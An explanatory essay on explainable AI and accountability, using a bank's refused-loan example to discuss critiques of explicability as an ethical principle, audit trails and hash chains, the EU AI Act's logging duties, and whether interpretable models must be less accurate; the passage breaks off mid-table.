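The second step is doubtful, because people can recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. The considerations Robbins calls inappropriate include unethical ones, such as race, and clearly irrelevant ones, such as star sign. A loan officer can rule out star signs without knowing everything relevant to repayment.

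In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues revisited a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. They had died less often in the training data, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care for more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send asthma patients home. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could tell that something was wrong without knowing everything else that predicts death from pneumonia.

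Robbins has an answer for considerations that nobody can classify. If a diagnostic model relied on a very specific eye colour, doctors would not know whether to accept this reason. They would have to test it, and if it held up they could add it to an ordinary program. That is fair, and it means an explanation cannot justify a decision that rests on an untested consideration. But people can still use an explanation to stop a decision that rests on a bad consideration, which is a large part of the control Robbins wants them to have.

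The third step fails because a list of considerations is not a rule for making decisions. Suppose the bank approves ten yes-or-no facts about applicants. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations of these facts, and the list does not determine which combinations should qualify for a loan. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give a missed payment relative to a steady job, and whether that weight should increase when debts are high. Experts can guess these weights, or a program can estimate them from past loans. The second method is machine learning, even if the result is a scoring table with four rows.

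Robbins could reply that the reviewer must now know which weights are acceptable, and nobody can tell by looking whether low debt payments deserve 25 points or 30. But the bank can test how well different weights predict repayment on loans that were not used to train the program. Whether the bank may use race at all is a moral question, which people can answer before seeing any data.

So the argument does not make machine learning redundant, but it does show that explanations are useless to a reviewer who has no standards to judge them by. It also gives the bank a reason to try a short rule built from approved considerations before it uses an 800-tree model, though the bank would have to test how much accuracy it would lose.

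### Outputs that people can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, grants that a reviewer who saw "race" in an explanation could reject the output, but the word would probably never appear. The bank would leave race out of the inputs, and the model might use substitutes for it, such as addresses, names or some combination of facts that nobody would recognise. Complex models are useful because they detect patterns that people cannot put into words. People therefore cannot judge how good a post hoc explanation of such a model is, just as they cannot judge a translation from a language they don't know.

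This is a serious problem for the bank, but it is almost the reverse of the earlier argument, in which the explanation was unnecessary because the reviewer already knew what mattered. Now the explanation is unreliable because the reviewer knows too little. The new argument is also narrower. The later paper covers only post hoc explanations of single outputs, so its argument does not apply to a scoring table, which nobody has to translate.

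Post hoc explanations can be tested, so the position is not quite as bad as the comparison suggests. Someone who knows no German can test the claim that "ziehen" means "pull" by trying a door. Likewise, the bank can test the claim that debts lowered the applicant's score by changing the debts in her file and running the model again. This checks only the factors mentioned in the explanation, so it won't reveal a hidden substitute for race. To look for one, the bank can compare how often the model wrongly rates people in different groups as bad risks, at least among those who got loans, without first having to put the pattern into words.

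Robbins also separates outputs that people can verify from those they cannot. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, and an identity card shows whether a face recognition system has found the right person. Robbins argues that these checks give people all the control they need, so an explanation has no ethical value. It may still have scientific value, because an unexpected feature of cancerous moles could be worth investigating. Nobody can verify that a hiring program has picked the best candidate, because even if she does well in the job, the pool may have contained someone better. People do need reasons here, because those are what a hiring committee argues about. But a post hoc explanation cannot reliably supply them, just as an outside committee that saw only the applications and the result could only guess at the hiring committee's reasons. Robbins concludes that post hoc explanations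 have no ethical value for either kind of output.

The distinction is useful, but a single system often makes both verifiable and unverifiable decisions. Robbins treats the refusal of a loan as unverifiable, but a bank that grants a loan eventually learns whether the borrower repays. Similarly, doctors biopsy the moles that a model flags and may never recheck those it clears. In both cases, the errors that most harm the person concerned are the least likely to be discovered. A clinic could look for them by following up a sample of the patients it had sent home, but a bank would have to lend money to people it expected to default.

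If nobody can check most refusals afterwards, the bank has more reason to examine its grounds for refusing beforehand. Robbins would agree, and recommends avoiding black-box models wherever people need to understand the decision.

### Four principles or five

Other critics accept the demand for explanations but deny that it should count as a principle. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021) studied radiology, one of the medical specialties that use AI most, by reading seven white papers and statements that professional associations had issued between 2018 and 2020. All seven called for some kind of understanding of AI systems, though three did so only implicitly, and all gave the systems' opacity as a reason. They also cited trust, the avoidance of errors and the need to justify a diagnosis. The French radiologists took the strictest position, writing that a doctor who cannot explain an algorithm's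 result to the patient must not use it even as a second opinion.

None of the associations referred to a framework with explicability as a fifth principle. Ursin and colleagues argue that they had no need to, because the four principles of medical ethics already cover their reasons:

- Doctors must understand a system in order to avoid harming patients, which falls under non-maleficence and beneficence.
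- Patients cannot give informed consent unless they understand how doctors reached a finding, which falls under autonomy.
- Patients who do not get the care they expected may demand to know why, which falls under justice.

An extra principle would then add nothing. It might also weaken the others, and it would make it harder to follow how they interact.

Seven documents from one specialty could not establish this, because other professions may have other reasons. The argument depends on the sorting, which also works quite well for the refused loan. If the applicant's file contains a stranger's debt, the bank has harmed her. If she cannot find out what to change, it has restricted her autonomy. If she cannot contest the decision when others can, it has treated her unjustly.

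Some critics extend the argument to AI in general. They call explicability an epistemic requirement, meaning that it gives people the knowledge they need to act on the real principles. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for an act only if they controlled it and knew what they were doing. The bank's managers cannot responsibly promise to treat applicants fairly unless they can find out how the model treats them. On this view, an opaque model that harmed nobody and treated everyone justly would break no ethical rule, whereas it would break one if explicability were a principle in its own right.

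Supporters of a fifth principle reply that these critics expect too much of a principle. Medical ethicists first conceived the four as mid-level principles, specific enough to guide doctors but general enough for people with very different moral theories to accept. Explicability seems to fit this description, since any plausible theory will condemn a professional who recklessly uses a tool that nobody can understand. A principle also doesn't have to stand alone. In 2005 Joseph DeMarco proposed a "mutuality principle" for medicine. When two of the four principles threaten to conflict, it requires doctors to look for a course of action that promotes all the basic values, rather than simply pick one and regret the other. This principle is about the other four but doesn't follow from them, and supporters think explicability works in a similar way.

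The comparison is good, but the appeal to recklessness is weaker than it seems. Doctors already rely on well-tested drugs that nobody can explain, so the theories may agree only that professionals must know when their tools fail, which they can often learn from testing. Even in this defence, explicability ranks below the four principles. Both sides therefore think it exists to serve other values, and much of their remaining disagreement is about the word "principle".

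The word still matters to people who write codes of ethics, because readers are less likely to overlook a demand that has its own heading. Even Ursin and colleagues see some use in naming explicability, because it reminds doctors that informing patients takes more than disclosing facts. But a separate heading also risks double counting. If the bank's ethics committee weighs the applicant's ability to contest the refusal under both autonomy and explicability, it counts one reason twice and may give up too much accuracy or security as a result.

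### Are people any easier to explain?

A loan officer may refuse someone on a hunch and think up the reason afterwards. Psychologists have often found a gap between what caused people's actions and the reasons they gave for them. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that much human decision-making has transparency problems, and that we ask more of machines than of people. Alex London made a similar point about medicine, arguing that the opacity of machine learning is not very different from that of doctors' routine judgements. If the principle of explicability applied to people as well as machines, much ordinary medicine and lending would violate it, but supporters who apply it only to machines have to justify the double standard.

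Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard. Other philosophers deny that people and machines are equally opaque. A doctor may be unable to say what led to a diagnosis, but she absorbed the norms of her profession in training, and outsiders can study those norms. A loan officer works from the bank's manuals and under its supervisors. People also shape a model by choosing its data and setting its limits, but the patterns it learns may not match any norm that people have discussed and accepted.

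This reply works for decisions that followed the norms, but if the officer refused the applicant because he disliked her accent, someone consulting the manual would find a respectable reason that played no part in his decision. An inspector can submit the same application to the model a thousand times with one detail changed, which would be impractical with a loan officer. It is therefore easier to find out what the model would have done in other circumstances than what an officer would have done, but harder to find a reason for the model's decision that a person would recognise.

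A better argument for stricter requirements for the model is its reach. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants at one desk, some of whom can go to another branch, while a flawed model refuses the same kind of applicant at every branch at once. This justifies heavier testing and better records for the model, but it doesn't show that its applicants deserve fuller explanations than the officer's. Robbins's view is more convincing on that point, since a refused loan does the same damage to a person's plans whether an officer or a model made the decision.

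### Explanation and justification

If people rarely give a true account of what went on in their heads, perhaps we should ask both people and machines for something else. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the reasons that support it. A judge may arrive at a verdict partly by intuition, but must set out in the written judgment the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. The judge does not have to provide a record of brain activity, and Górski thinks that technical explanations often give people the equivalent of one, for example when a lender reports the mathematical weight of each input. The lender also cannot simply report that a model produced the score, just as a court cannot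 simply report that an expert decided the case.

Górski applies this to the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were due to apply from November 2026. When a lender's assessment of an applicant's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation. It must cover the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. She can also express her point of view. The directive should also help an applicant whom a loan officer refused on a model's advice, because the assessment need only "involve" automated processing. She need not wait for the AI Act's right to explanation, which may not be usable until December 2027.

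The directive does not define "logic". The GDPR uses similar language, and some courts have read it narrowly. In 2023, before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, an appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company had to disclose only the weights that its system gave to each factor across all cases. An applicant could learn from such a list that income usually counts for half the score, but not that her credit history decided her own case. Górski wants a broad reading that would also require the lender to justify its decision by saying which facts it relied on, why they were relevant, and how they supported the refusal under the law and the contract. So, despite the paper's title, Górski argues for a stronger right to explanation.

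This would give the applicant much more to argue with, but a sound justification can hide the real reason for a decision. Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that correctly labels someone a dangerous criminal, but does so because of his race. The label may be justified, yet a judge would want to know how the algorithm arrived at it. Similarly, the bank could refuse the applicant because of her address and then truthfully write that her debt payments exceed a third of her income.

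Language models increase this danger. Górski suggests that they could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, supported by a layer of logical rules because the models sometimes state falsehoods. The bank could then produce persuasive letters with almost no effort. Somebody would have to check that the reasons in the letter were the ones that affected the score, which would require a faithful technical explanation even if the applicant never read it.

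The comparison with judges also depends on whether someone else can decide the case again. A higher court can often reconsider a case from the same file, so the first judge's actual reasoning matters less. The applicant would likewise depend less on the bank's account of its reasons if an independent reviewer could decide her case afresh. Without such a reviewer, a justification that omits the actual cause protects the bank more than it protects the applicant.

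### If explicability is only a means

*Explanation needs and ethical demands* (Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) rejects the claim that only explainable AI is good AI. It argues that explainability should not count as a value in itself, because explanations are not useful, appropriate or wanted in every case. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviews the reasons researchers have given for and against requiring explainability in systems that support medical decisions, and finds no clear agreement.

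If explicability is a means to something else, a conflict between it and another value may disappear when a different means will do. If a bank told customers exactly how its fraud model picks out suspicious purchases, thieves would learn what to avoid. But an honest customer mainly wants her card to work, and she can get that by confirming the purchase, so the bank can keep the method secret without depriving her of anything she needs.

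Something similar might work for loans. Suppose the bank used its 800 trees only to approve applications. Anyone whose predicted risk of default was below 15 per cent would get a loan at once. An employee would assess everyone else with the scoring table and write to anyone refused. Few people need an explanation for getting a loan, and the bank could explain the procedure behind every refusal. It would also keep some of the benefit of the more complex model.

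The arrangement has drawbacks. The bank must pay the employees, who may be harder on applicants because they know the model did not approve them. If the model overestimates the risk for some group, members of that group will wait longer and face a second test that others avoid. But the bank would no longer have to choose between using the model and being able to explain its refusals.

Some philosophers think that explanations are also valuable in themselves, because a system that nobody can explain may dehumanise the people it judges. Ursin and colleagues come close to this view, although they reject a fifth principle. A patient with an untreatable disease may still want to understand it, and they think that doctors who respect her must explain how they assessed her condition. The explanation is part of treating her with respect rather than a means to some further result, just as an apology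 is part of making amends and cannot be replaced by money.

If the refused applicant has a claim of this kind, the bank still owes her its reasons even after an audit, an appeal or a second assessment has given her everything else she needs. Calling explicability a requirement of autonomy rather than a principle does not remove that claim. The bank may be right to withhold its reasons to protect a trade secret or another customer's privacy, but no substitute fully replaces them for her.

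## What must be recorded to trace a decision, and what do the records achieve?

Even if the bank gives the applicant its reasons, someone may later need to find out what happened to her application. She might complain, a regulator might investigate, or the bank might find a fault in its model and want to know who else it wrongly refused. All of them would need records the bank's staff had decided to keep before anyone asked for them.

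### Working backwards from the refusal

An inspector who starts from the refusal letter can take each step back only if the bank kept the right things:

| Step | What the bank must have kept | What the inspector can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The 23 per cent score, the 15 per cent limit, the time, the letter | Whether the refusal followed from the score |
| Input | The exact details the model received, and where each came from | Whether her file contained a stranger's debt |
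| Model | The exact version and its settings | Which model scored her |
| Approval | Who approved the model and the limit, and on what evidence | Who answers for them |
| Training run | The code, the loss function, the settings | Whether the bank trained for average error |
| Training data | The sources, the exclusions, the meaning of "default" | Whether the past loans were a fair guide |
| Later changes | Every update and correction since | Whether the fault persists |

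Some of these records are harder to keep than they look. The bank has to store the applicant's details as they stood when the model scored her. If it stores only a link to her credit file, and the credit bureau corrects the file a week later, the inspector will rerun the model on different facts and get a different score. The bank also has to record how the labels in the training data were defined. If a borrower was labeled as having "defaulted" after, say, 90 days without a payment, a limit of 30 days would have produced a different model.

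Language models, unlike the bank's 800 trees, often give different outputs for the same input because they choose their words partly at random. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, asks developers of such models to store intermediate calculations if nobody could otherwise reproduce a result, or to justify not storing them.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. To investigate, the bank would need to know which version of the language model was running, with which standing instructions and settings, what emergency fixes engineers had made, and who had authorised all this. Companies often scatter this information across configuration files, engineering tools and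 email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single time-ordered ledger that holds approvals and waivers alongside the technical events, and they have written a software library to record them. The library is a proof of concept, which shows that such a ledger is feasible but not that it improves investigations.

The record of an approval should show what the decision was based on, as well as who made it and when. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an entry such as "selected tool A" leaves out the alternatives, the constraints and the evidence available at the time. "Version 4.2 approved" likewise doesn't show whether the managers knew that a short scoring table had performed almost as well. Asking them a year later is a poor substitute for a record, since they may give the reasons they wish they had had.

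A decision may also draw on several systems. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) lists six things that a decision record should contain, including any human override. It found five of them in earlier proposals, but none of the sources it examined included the sixth, a record of which systems contributed and how the organisation combined their outputs. If the bank's fraud check, its default model and the credit bureau each keep their own log, all three logs can be complete without showing which system led to the refusal.

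### Linking the records and detecting changes

The inspector also needs to know how the records relate to one another. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a standard way of describing this, called PROV. It represents history as a graph with three kinds of node. An *entity* is a thing, such as a dataset, a model or a score. An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a training run. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Labelled links connect them, and part of the graph for the refused loan might look like this:

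```
score of 23%     wasGeneratedBy     scoring run
scoring run      used               applicant's details
scoring run      used               model 4.2
model 4.2        wasGeneratedBy     training run
training run     used               past loans
training run     wasAssociatedWith  data scientist
data scientist   actedOnBehalfOf    bank
```

The inspector can read down the graph from the score to the data scientist in four links. The bank can also read it in the other direction. If the bank discovers that one branch had been entering debts under the wrong names, it can find every model trained on that branch's loans and every applicant those models scored. Naja, Markovic and colleagues, in *A Semantic Framework to Support AI System Accountability and Audit*, propose graphs of this kind for AI systems and argue that organisations must plan record-keeping for each stage of a system's life.

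Someone at the bank might be tempted to edit the records after a complaint. Engineers guard against this with a hash function $H$, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. If a single character in the file changes, the digest changes too, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same digest. In a hash chain, the digest $h_k$ of each new record $r_k$ also depends on the digest before it:

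$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, r_k)$$

The sign $\|$ means joining the two pieces of text. If a manager changes the limit in record 500 from 15 to 25 per cent, $h_{500}$ changes, and so does every later digest. In a Merkle tree, a related structure, a program hashes records in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains. Since $2^{20}$ is about a million, the bank can prove that the applicant's refusal is among a million records by giving her about 20 digests, without showing her anyone else's file.

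Either method works only if an outsider holds a copy of an earlier digest, because otherwise the manager could edit the record and recalculate everything after it. Even with that copy, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) observes, these methods protect records once they exist but do not determine which events an organisation records. They also protect an entry whether or not it is true.

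A digest can also expose a change that a version number misses. An engineer could replace the model behind "version 4.2" without changing the label, but a digest of the original model file would no longer match. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) examined the documentation of 47 platforms on which companies build, release and run software. None recorded by default a digest covering everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour, such as the model version, its instructions and its tools. Of the 27 platforms specifically for AI, 16 gave the configuration a fixed version number by default. Azarang, an independent researcher, used language models to grade each platform twice, and the survey covers what the companies document, which may differ from what their platforms do. For a model like the bank's, whose behaviour depends on a few fixed files, a digest of those files would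 be enough, and the bank could calculate it itself.

### Why the trail should lead to a person

Williams, Cloete and colleagues report in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (2022) that the word "traceability" comes from logistics, where it means being able to follow goods through production. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, sets a more demanding standard, under which people must be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, so that they can use the records to explain why it behaves as it does.

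Recording a model's purpose matters. Suppose the bank had built model 4.2 to decide which customers should get a leaflet about credit cards, where a wrong prediction costs only a stamp, and a manager later used it for loans. The log of the applicant's refusal would look normal. Only a record of the model's purpose would show that it should not have been used to decide her case.

Kroll also sees traceability as a way to put accountability into practice. An engineer can't build an accountable system without knowing what it has to do, so Kroll collected the versions of traceability in AI principles and policy documents from around the world, derived software requirements from them, and matched these to existing tools and procedures to find out what was missing. An engineer can test whether a system stores the input to every decision, but it is much harder to test whether anyone will read the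 record and act on it.

The bank's own records can't cover the whole history, because much of its data comes from elsewhere. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) argue that people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one organisation to another. They propose recording the whole chain, including the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects. The stranger's debt in the applicant's file may have started with a shop's typing error and passed through a debt collector to the credit bureau. If only the bank corrects it, the next lender will refuse her too. The bureau may also have recorded her application, and other lenders may count that against her.

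This is a good account of what she would need, but Singh and colleagues offer it as a direction for research, not a working system. Every organisation in the chain would have to keep compatible records and let others use them. For groups of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping the trail coherent. Nobody coordinates the shop, the debt collector, the bureau and the bank in this way, so a law or a contract would have to assign that responsibility.

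Philosophers have a deeper reason for wanting to trace decisions back to a person. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias applied to learning machines the old idea that responsibility requires knowledge and control. The makers of such a machine don't write its rules and can't fully predict them, so Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what it does. The bank's data scientists might say that they never chose the combination of facts that gave the applicant 23 per cent and couldn't have foreseen it.

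Good records would make this a poor excuse. Somebody chose to release a model whose individual mistakes nobody could predict, either knew its error rate in tests or failed to ask, and decided that no employee needed to review refusals. An audit trail can identify that person and show what they knew at the time. Matthias could reply that this person is responsible for releasing the model, but that even a careful release may be followed by a wrong refusal for which nobody is to blame. That is true, but the bank could still owe the applicant a remedy, just as companies must sometimes compensate people injured by their products even when nobody is at fault.

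Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a stricter standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and was in a position to understand both what it could do and that others might rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

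A name in a log doesn't satisfy this condition. If the manager who approved model 4.2 signed off forty models that afternoon, the log identifies someone who had no real chance to understand any of them. To show that it meets the condition, the bank would have to record what the manager read, how long the review took and what training the manager had. Such records could reveal that nobody understood the model, but the bank could correct that only by changing how it approves models.

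### Showing what happened without justifying it

Azarang distinguishes three questions about a system's records. Provenance concerns where a thing came from, and traceability how things relate to one another. Justifiability concerns whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to allow the next step, and it is the only one of the three questions to which the answer can be a refusal. Azarang applies it to the release of software and sets four conditions:

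- The files that the organisation released are the files it tested.
- The rest of the configuration, such as settings and instructions, is also what it tested.
- The test results come from that configuration and not from an earlier one.
- Someone entitled to approve the release approved this configuration, after seeing the evidence.

Suppose the bank's records contain a test report from 3 March, an approval from 5 March and a release on 6 March. The inspector can trace all three, but then notices that the report covers version 4.1, not the version that was released. The records contained everything needed to stop the release, but nobody had set up a check that would stop it. Azarang began with a similar case, in which a company's automated process had approved a release based on fourteen records, even though the field identifying what had been tested was empty in every one.

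Azarang also looked at 30 public software projects, 15 of which had adopted tools for linking released files to the process that built them. An outsider could verify the link in five of the 15, found it missing in two, and could not check the other eight, mostly because they published only source code in the place examined. The sample is small and these were ordinary software projects, but most of those that had adopted the tools still left outsiders unable to use the records.

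The four conditions are useful, but they concern only procedure. A manager can meet them all by approving the right version on the right day without thinking. A bank can also meet them all by correctly testing, approving and releasing a model that discriminates. Meeting the conditions justifies the release under the bank's own procedure, but doesn't establish that the applicant should have been refused.

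Logs of individual decisions have a similar weakness. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing AI agents, notes that a log can record events in order without showing whether the evidence supported a claim. The mortgage chatbot's log might show that it looked up current interest rates and then recommended a product, even if the rates gave no reason to recommend it.

Whether the records help the applicant also depends on whom the bank designed them for. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which features each described clearly:

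| Feature | Documents describing it clearly |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Monitoring or a record of its actions | 37 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that developers mostly keep these records to find faults. A log may show that an agent called an airline's booking system, for example, even though the traveller never saw the final fare. The figures need some caution because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and one person did the main coding. Researchers describing an agent's abilities also have little reason to mention a complaints procedure, so the study shows what people publish, and companies may have controls that they don't describe.

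The complaint about audience still applies to the bank. Its engineers need the model's inputs and settings, while the applicant needs a reference number, the facts the bank used, the name of the office responsible and a way to object. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience its own view, tied to the same underlying record so that the versions stay consistent. This is better than sending the applicant the full log, which she couldn't understand and which might expose other people's data.

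People also behave differently when they know that others will read their records. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, in *Accountability Capture* (2025), surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist record-keeping. In its summary of such evidence, *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that most respondents who reported a change in their organisation called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in favourable categories or falsified entries. The survey does not establish how common this is. At the bank, a committee that expects the regulator to read its minutes might record a unanimous approval and discuss its doubts only outside the meeting, and a hash chain would preserve those incomplete minutes unchanged.

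### Where the trail ends at X

In November 2026 Bekavac and Mayer (2026) published an audit that shows how far outsiders can trace a real system from its code. The social network X had voluntarily released much of the code that selects posts for its users, first in 2023 and again in a large update in September 2025. The release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. So they started at the timeline that users see and followed each decision back to the components and data that produced it. They ignored any code that the current system no longer reaches, and recorded a dead end wherever running code depended on something missing from the release. They also sorted components into four classes:

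| Class | What an auditor can see | Example at X |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours drop out |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | A reduction for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | That the code calls another system | Labels from Grok, X's language model |
| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

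One of their examples is a reply by a paying user, shown to somebody who doesn't follow that user. An external model estimates the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$ of 15 kinds of response, such as liking or reposting. The code multiplies each by a weight $w_k$, adds them up, and applies two reductions of 0.75, one because the viewer doesn't follow the user and one because the post is a reply:

$$s = 0.75 \times 0.75 \times \sum_{k=1}^{15} w_k\, p_k$$

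An auditor who has this formula still can't tell how X would rank the reply. The release omits the model that supplies the probabilities. The published code sets every weight to zero, which would give every post the same score, so X must set the real weights elsewhere. X may also override the reductions.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, which affected the most important steps: which posts X filters out and how it ranks the rest. They also found 36 references to missing values in code that no longer runs, which would have looked like more dead ends if they hadn't checked for unused code. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying users by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. An auditor who didn't check whether this code still ran might wrongly accuse X of a practice it had dropped. But the 2025 code still gives the ranking model data on who has paid, and the release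 doesn't show how much difference that makes.

Grok is a language model, so it may label the same post differently when run again. To trace a decision that relied on one of its labels, an auditor would need the label X stored at the time, even if X published the model and its instructions.

The audit has limits, most of which Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge. They studied the code without seeing it run, and outsiders cannot confirm that it is the code X uses. They did not analyse a rewritten version that X published in January 2026. X may also hold complete internal records, so its engineers might be able to trace decisions past the dead ends that outsiders reach. The list of dead ends is most useful for deciding what data to request. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers ask very large platforms for non-public data, and a researcher who knows that 30 ranking weights are missing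 can ask for them.

### What the AI Act requires

X voluntarily published its code, but the EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk systems such as the bank's. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, and a bank that builds its own model counts as both.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article prescribes minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring, so a bank could dispute whether it must log every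 detail its model received about an applicant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation required by financial services law. Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. If the bank kept its logs for only six months and the applicant complained after eight, the inspector could still learn how the bank had built model 4.2, but perhaps not what data about her the model had received. She could argue that six months does not suit the purpose of a lending system, since borrowers take years to repay. However, data protection law gives the bank reasons to delete her details early.

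None of these three duties applies yet. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, made the postponement to December 2027 final for uses such as credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to another firm, Garrigues. Even after these dates, under Article 111, a private company's existing system will be covered only if its design changes significantly after the duties start to apply. A bank that keeps using model 4.2 could therefore remain outside the rules for years, and a regulator who suspected that it had quietly rebuilt the model would need a record of the old version to prove it.

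## Does an explainable system have to be less accurate?

An inspector with complete records could tell which model the bank used to refuse the applicant, but not whether the bank could have used one that she could follow. The bank may reply that its 800 trees predict default better than any scoring table, so a simpler model would wrongly refuse more people. The bank can test this claim, and on data like its own the difference in accuracy is often small.

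### Why a simpler model might predict worse

To get a model that people can follow, the bank has to limit the family of rules that its training program may search. Let $S$ be the set of short scoring tables, $H$ a wider family that includes them, and $R(h)$ the share of future applicants about whom a rule $h$ is wrong. Then

$$\min_{h \in H} R(h) \le \min_{h \in S} R(h)$$

If a wider family of rules includes every scoring table, its best rule can't be less accurate than the best table. It will be more accurate if the data contain patterns that no table can express. Suppose a missed payment is a bad sign for someone with a steady salary but means little for a self-employed person whose customers pay late. A table that adds up points has to give the missed payment the same weight in both cases, but a decision tree can first separate applicants by how they earn their living.

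Agarwal proves that, under one formal definition of simplicity, for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. But Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general. They think such a proof would be hard to find because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition.

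The inequality also compares the best rules in each family, and the bank doesn't know which rules those are. It has a limited number of past loans, and a program that searches a very wide family may choose a rule that fits chance patterns in those loans. A scoring table is less prone to this, so it may do better on new applicants. Many defaults also follow an illness, a divorce or a lost job, which no model can predict from an application form. When much of the outcome is unpredictable, many rules do about equally well, and one of them may be simple.

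Grote and Buchholz report that formal work by Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and others supports this idea for many problems with tabular data, where each column stands for something meaningful, such as income. In a photograph, by contrast, a single pixel means almost nothing, so a table that assigned points to pixels would be useless.

All this concerns interpretable models. If the bank keeps its 800 trees and adds a post hoc explanation, it loses no accuracy, because the applicant's score is 23 per cent with or without the letter. One drawback is the risk that the letter misrepresents how the model reached the score.

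### Two answers from 2019

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and urged people to use interpretable models when the stakes are high. One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, a commercial program with secret workings that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin proposed replacing it with a three-rule model that used only the defendant's age, sex and number of past crimes, and predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did. If this is right, the complexity and secrecy of COMPAS did not make the courts' predictions more accurate.

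In the same year, Alex London, the bioethicist who compared opaque systems to well-tested pills, gave nearly opposite advice for medicine. London thought the most powerful methods do sacrifice our access to what the machine has learned for greater accuracy, and that doctors should often accept this tradeoff. Plausible theories about how a treatment works have misled doctors before, so a good trial may be better evidence than an explanation that makes sense.

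Rudin and London disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rudin wrote that there is *often* no significant difference in accuracy, and was referring to problems with structured data and meaningful features. Some of the most impressive medical systems read images, and nobody has a three-rule model that can replace them. London's advice applies where the explainable system is less accurate, and it depends on careful testing. A bank can't test its refusals the way a hospital can test its diagnoses, so even if its model is very accurate for past borrowers, the bank has weaker evidence about people like the applicant.

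Evidence that the accuracy gap is often small predates this debate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand, published more than fifteen years ago, that simple models often achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a public collection of data sets. The remaining difference can still matter. Suppose a bank has 10,000 borrowers and would be wrong about 2,000 of them if it assumed everyone would repay, while its best complex model is wrong about 500. A simple model with 90 per cent of that improvement would be wrong about 650, so it would misjudge 150 more people. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 16 classification tasks from drug research, where opaque combinations of models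 were more accurate but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited.

### A test on schools and houses

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured accuracy and intelligibility together. They used two public data sets. One had 1,044 records of Portuguese students, from which models predicted who would fail, so that a school could offer extra tutoring. The other had 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, from which models predicted whether a house was worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors knew where to go. In both cases they assumed that staff could deal with only a quarter of the students or houses. These are the results for the best model of each kind:

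| | Opaque | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Students: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
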